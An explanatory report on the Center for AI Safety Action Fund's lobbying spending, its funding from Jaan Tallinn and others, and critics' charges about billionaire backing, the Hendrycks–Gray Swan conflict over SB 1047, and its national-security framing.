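Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), organisations and lobbying firms file quarterly reports. The form, as in Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), has one line for a lobbying firm's income from a client and another for the expenses of an organisation with its own lobbyists. Filers round these sums to the nearest $10,000. ProPublica warns that some filers also include spending that doesn't belong there, such as the cost of lobbying state governments.

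The Action Fund spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2023, its first full quarter, according to Politico's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, which mistakenly attributes the spending to CAIS. That was most of the Action Fund's total spending that year. Almost all of its $106,636 payroll for 2023 must have counted as lobbying.

| Period | Action Fund's own reports | Outside firms' reports | Both added together |
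|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2023 | Close to $100,000 | None | Close to $100,000 |
| 2024 | $270,000 | $220,000 (Akin $160,000, Michael Best $60,000) | $490,000 |
| 2025 | $310,000 | $110,000 | $420,000 |

Longterm Wiki gives the two larger totals, $490,000 and $420,000, which appear to add the Action Fund's reported spending to the amounts its outside firms reported. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles the filings, gives only $270,000 for 2024. Under official guidance, organisations with their own lobbyists should include what they pay outside firms in their reports. If the Action Fund did so, its $270,000 already includes the $220,000 that Akin and Michael Best reported, and adding the two counts that money twice. That would leave only $50,000 for the work of its own staff.

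That seems low. Krovi's pay and benefits for the year were almost six times that, and the Action Fund had reported close to $100,000 for a single quarter of staff work the year before. It may have left the outside firms out of its reports by mistake, in which case $490,000 is right. Or its staff may have spent most of 2024 on California, which the federal reports don't cover. The Action Fund therefore spent at least $270,000 on federal lobbying in 2024, and perhaps as much as $490,000. Its spending rose in 2025 by the lower count and fell by the higher one.

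The tax return gives a third number for 2024, $501,237 in fees to outside lobbyists, as Siviq shows. This covers state and federal lobbying but excludes the Action Fund's own staff. Subtracting the two Washington firms' $220,000 leaves about $281,000, most of which probably went to lobbying on SB 1047. The Action Fund may therefore have paid outside lobbyists more for one California bill than for all its work in Congress that year.

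### How that compares with others

The Action Fund's spending is ordinary for an AI safety group. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted the government to license high-risk AI systems, also spent close to $100,000 in the last quarter of 2023. The center spent $151,756 in the first half of 2025, all on its own staff, according to quarterly figures from Legis1, a site that tracks Congress. Half of the Action Fund's 2025 total would be $155,000 by the lower count and $210,000 by the higher.

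Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that supports AI regulation, seems to have spent considerably more. Douglass Calidas, who worked for the group, filed a report in the U.S. Senate (2024) lobbying database that lists $230,000 for the third quarter of 2024 alone. The Action Fund reported $270,000 for the whole year.

AI companies spend far more on lobbying. Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that Anthropic spent just over $5.1 million from 2023 to the end of 2025, including $210,000 in 2023. Its spending in 2024 and 2025 was therefore about $4.9 million, between five and eight times the Action Fund's total for those years. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.1 million, more than the Action Fund spent in 2024 and 2025 combined, by either count.

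## Who funds it, and do the critics' charges hold up?

Most of the money behind the Action Fund's lobbying comes from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who sat on CAIS's board and spoke at the Washington reception. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant process that publishes lists of its awards. Without those lists, outsiders would know very little about the Action Fund's donors, because its public tax returns show donation totals but not donors' names.

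### The money on record

The Action Fund raised $718,870 in 2023 and $3,532,366 in 2024, according to Siviq. It spent $25,176 on fundraising in 2024, less than one cent per dollar raised, which suggests a few large donors rather than many small ones. CAIS had revenue of $10.2 million in 2024, according to Lucido Data's *Center for AI Safety Inc*.

Tallinn awarded the Action Fund $600,000 for the second half of 2023, equal to more than four-fifths of its income that year. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists three amounts: $22,125, $397,875 and, in brackets, $600,000. The bracketed amount is a "speculation grant", an advance that an applicant can get before a panel has finished its assessments. If the advance is larger than the panel's recommendation, the applicant keeps the advance and gets nothing more. The other two amounts total $420,000, so the award was the advance alone.

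By contrast, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommendation of $1,621,000, with an advance of $1,120,000 in brackets. Because the advance was smaller than the recommendation, it is almost certainly part of the $1,621,000, and adding the two would count it twice.

Tallinn also gave the Action Fund $1 million that year outside the grant round. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety, Action Fund* (2026) lists the Action Fund as the recipient in its own entry but CAIS in the evidence below it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list shows that Tallinn gave $1 million to each organisation, and the wiki's automatic check seems to have matched the wrong one.

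| Tallinn's awards | Action Fund | CAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Grant round, second half of 2023 | $600,000 | $909,154 |
| Gifts outside the round, 2024 | $1,000,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Grant round, 2024 | $1,621,000 | $1,146,000 |
| Grant round, 2025 | $772,000 | $433,911 |
| Total | $3,993,000 | $3,789,065 |

The 2025 figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which warns that a few recommendations may never become grants. The 2024 awards equal 74% of the Action Fund's donations that year. Some of that money may not have arrived until 2025, but if only the $1 million gift and the advance arrived in 2024, Tallinn's share was still 60%. Other donors, whose names are not public, gave between $0.9 million and $1.4 million.

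Tallinn sets the amounts in the grant rounds with help from a panel of "recommenders," who estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant. He decides how much to trust each recommender, software combines the estimates, and he can adjust the result. The Action Fund's award was the largest in the 2024 round, in which recommended grants totaled about $19 million.

Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten supported SB 1047, was one of the six recommenders on the track that provided most of that award. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Calvin about the bill for The Cognitive Revolution, was a recommender in 2025. The fund publishes only totals for each track, so it's unclear what either man recommended. But readers of their coverage should know that both sat on panels that sent the Action Fund money.

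### Did Open Philanthropy fund it?

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made grants to CAIS. Critics often trace the Action Fund's money to Open Philanthropy, but they usually have these CAIS grants in mind. The first was $5,160,000 for general support, apparently in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) lists another $1,433,000 in February 2023 for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, added $4,025,729 in April. The last was an "exit grant" of $1,866,559 in October 2023, which Open Philanthropy (2023) expected to support CAIS for about a year. The four grants total about $12.5 million.

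None of these records shows a grant to the Action Fund, but that doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy never made one. Its own 501(c)(4) spent $58.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. Kindora, a site that profiles grantmakers, lists AI safety community-building among the causes this 501(c)(4) supports. The 501(c)(4) has to list its larger grants to other organisations on its tax returns, so a direct gift to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund should appear there.

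The exit grant may also have helped the Action Fund a little, indirectly, because it supported CAIS while CAIS was probably donating services and office space to the fund.

The law allows this uncertainty because a 501(c)(4) must publish its income, its spending and its leaders' pay, but not its donors' names. In the public data from the Action Fund's 2024 return, the donor fields read "RESTRICTED". Most charities, including CAIS, can also keep donors' names private, but they can do much less lobbying.

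Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises another AI safety group, Public First Action, for using a 501(c)(4) to obscure its funding while wanting AI companies to be more open. The same complaint applies to the Action Fund, which has asked for reporting requirements for AI developers, but less strongly, because Tallinn's process makes most of the money public and the Action Fund reported no election spending for 2024. The Action Fund could still voluntarily name its other large donors.

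### Billionaires, big AI companies and present harms

In February 2024, the Politico reporter Borderlon wrote that the Action Fund and the Center for AI Policy had begun lobbying with money from tech billionaires. Critics quoted in the article called the lobbying a smokescreen. They argued that talk of extinction would lead to rules that small AI companies couldn't afford, and would distract legislators from job losses and discrimination. An earlier Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, had made a similar case about Open Philanthropy, which was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

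David Sacks, President Trump's AI and crypto czar, took the charge much further in November 2025. He blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, according to Fortune (2025). The Action Fund had raised about $4.3 million by the end of 2024, less than 0.5 per cent of that amount. Most Californians polled supported SB 1047, though presumably few of them had heard of the Action Fund.

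Calvin replied to Politico that the risks of AI "remain neglected" and that rapid development was in danger of outpacing efforts to deal with them. This is a reason to lobby about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't address who pays for the lobbying or who gains from it.

The critics are right about who funds the group. Relying on one billionaire, Tallinn, for most of its income doesn't make its arguments wrong, but it does give the group good reason to stay close to his views. Tallinn also has a financial interest in the industry, since he led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

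The claim that the Action Fund serves large AI companies is much weaker, at least for SB 1047. The bill spared start-ups training cheaper models, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Some of the toughest ideas in the Politico article, such as permits for "high-risk" systems and a government power to pause projects, were the Center for AI Policy's, not the Action Fund's. The claim is somewhat stronger for the Action Fund's current work on chips. Nvidia dislikes the Chip Security Act, but American AI developers would benefit if their Chinese rivals had fewer chips.

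The Action Fund does little about present harms, and its main requests to Washington leave out discrimination and job losses. But to show that it crowds these issues out, critics would need to identify a bill or budget that lost support because of it. California is a poor example, because Newsom signed several laws on deepfakes and other AI-generated content in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047.

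Tallinn's own giving is mixed too. His 2024 round included a "Fairness Track", whose recommenders directed $2.26 million to groups such as Brown University's AI Governance Lab. They gave nothing to the Action Fund in 2024 or 2025. But the track accounted for only about an eighth of the round's money, so the critics have a point about his priorities.

### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The most specific charge, made by Pirate Wires, is that Hendrycks could profit from a market his lobbying group was helping to create. He co-founded Gray Swan, an AI safety company that launched publicly in July 2024, six weeks before the final votes on SB 1047. Its products at launch were Shade, which tests AI models for weaknesses, and Cygnet, a model designed to resist misuse.

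Critics allege that Wiener contacted CAIS about regulating AI, and that CAIS set up the Action Fund, which then wrote the bill "in all but name". In their account, the bill would force developers to test their models and hire outside auditors, Gray Swan would sell them tools for this, and its methods might become the standard by which courts and regulators judged everyone else. Hendrycks had promoted the bill online and testified for it before a legislative committee on 2 July, two weeks before the launch.

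Several parts of the critics' case are weaker than they look. Calvin described the Action Fund's role as "technical advising" and said Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. The sponsors influenced the bill's wording, but an Assembly committee added the compulsory audits. Pirate Wires also had to correct its claim that a new state agency would choose the auditors, an arrangement that would have given a company with friends in government a much bigger opportunity.

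Hendrycks replied that the audits would resemble those of an accounting firm. An auditor would check whether a company had done the tests it promised, but not whether the tests were good enough. He said that Gray Swan did not intend to offer such audits and that, as an adviser, he had no part in any such work.

Pirate Wires answered this well by pointing out that an auditor needs test results to check, and a developer could buy a tool like Shade to produce them. Gray Swan could therefore gain from the bill without auditing anyone. The outlet also noted that the company's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", a bigger role than his reply suggested.

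On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that it took no position on SB 1047, would never be "an AI compliance auditing company", and would not design products to satisfy the bill's audit requirements. It said Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an adviser without pay or equity. The promise about products doesn't cover the safety testing that the bill also required, so it doesn't fully answer Pirate Wires' criticism.

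The divestment matters more because it meant that Hendrycks would no longer gain as an owner if the bill became law and Gray Swan's sales rose. But he had held a stake while he campaigned for the bill, including when he testified, and legislators may not have known about a company that had yet to launch. Gray Swan also didn't say whether he would sell the shares or give them up. He should have dealt with the conflict before he testified instead of three weeks later.

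There is little reason to think money was his motive. He organised the extinction statement more than a year before Gray Swan launched. His token salary at xAI also suggests that he tries to keep his advice separate from his finances. xAI was building large models, so the bill would probably have added to its duties. But his unpaid roles still give him influence in the industry, and divestment doesn't address Pirate Wires' worry that one person might help write the rules and also shape how companies meet them.

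### Conservative allies and grassroots campaigns

The Bull Moose Project, a group that supports President Trump's "America First" politics, accuses the wider AI safety movement of hiding behind Republicans. In a 2026 report, it claimed that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion in six years and hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026).

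The $5.9 billion is a very misleading measure of AI lobbying. It includes general grantmaking by a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving, which also spends heavily on causes such as global health. The *New York Post*, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, reported that just over $611 million went to candidates, "dark money groups" and AI safety organisations. That is about a tenth of the total, and it still includes both campaign donations and research grants. The Action Fund's total income for 2023 and 2024 was less than a thousandth of the $5.9 billion.

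Pixel Envy, a technology blog, called the *Post*'s coverage deceptive and objected to its sources. The Bull Moose Project has financial connections to the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million. The *Post* also quoted the head of Build American AI without explaining that the group belongs to Leading the Future, a political network whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Another donor is Ron Conway, the investor whom Astral Codex Ten named in its theory about the SB 1047 veto. Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025, about 35 times what the Action Fund took in during 2024. These ties don't make the Bull Moose figures false, but the people using them have large donors too, and a stake in the outcome.

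Humans First, a campaign that grew out of a CAIS project, is the better evidence for disguise. In March 2026 it held a meeting in a New York church hall, with organisers and speakers from both left and right. A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. In May, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to have the most powerful AI models examined and approved before release. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, accused the campaign's backers of changing "the wrapper on a product".

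Kremer told the Washington Examiner that left and right worked too differently for the joint campaign to succeed. She said Humans First had separated from CAIS before she joined, had taken no money from Moskovitz, and was still raising funds. She also said Moskovitz hadn't donated to CAIS for several years, which fits the exit grant of October 2023. The Examiner reports early funding from Open Philanthropy but gives no amount and doesn't make clear whether it went to Humans First or to CAIS.

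Humans First has roots in the AI safety movement, and its members ought to know that. But its origins don't show that CAIS controls it now, or that Kremer's supporters are insincere. These reports link Humans First to CAIS, but they contain no evidence that the Action Fund created, paid for or directed it.

The Action Fund has courted Republicans more since 2025, as most lobbying groups do when Republicans control Congress and the White House. It does so openly, under its own name, and still works with Democrats. When it endorsed the Chip Security Act, it thanked three Republicans and two Democrats.

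### Does the national security framing feed a race with China?

Some effective altruists who share the Action Fund's fears about AI have a different objection. They worry that "national security" has become a euphemism for keeping America dominant, with perhaps a small gain in safety as a side effect. If the US government treats AI as a contest with China, it may push American companies to move faster. Efforts to hold back Chinese AI could also damage relations when the two countries need to agree on limits, and might even make a war over Taiwan more likely.

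The Action Fund's language gives the critics cause for concern. In its advice on the AI Action Plan, it wanted the United States to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology". This is an odd goal for a group whose recommendations draw on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper meant to discourage such races. When the fund joined the ASAP coalition, it again stressed that the United States should lead the world.

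Its defenders reply that the rivalry already exists and that a safety group can't end it. National security officials will have a large part in any future treaty on AI, so it makes sense to work with them now. A larger American lead could also give companies time to be careful, because they would worry less about falling behind. And many people who want safe AI would still prefer that an authoritarian government not build the most powerful systems first.

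Location checks are the best argument for the framing, because even someone who dislikes the rivalry can find them useful. They can help enforce export rules, and could one day help countries verify an agreement to limit AI, since inspectors would need to know where the chips were. Tallinn seems to see chips this way. In 2024 he gave CAIS $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and gave others $900,000 to develop chips with built-in controls. He also gave $500,000 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring Chinese and Western scientists together.

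The argument about a larger lead is less convincing. It holds only if American companies use the extra time to make their systems safer, and denying chips to China doesn't make them do that. SB 1047 would have put direct pressure on those companies, but the Action Fund has since devoted far more public effort to chip tracking than to rules for American developers. So the critics are right that its current campaign does little about the risks from AI built in America, even if tracking chips is a good idea.
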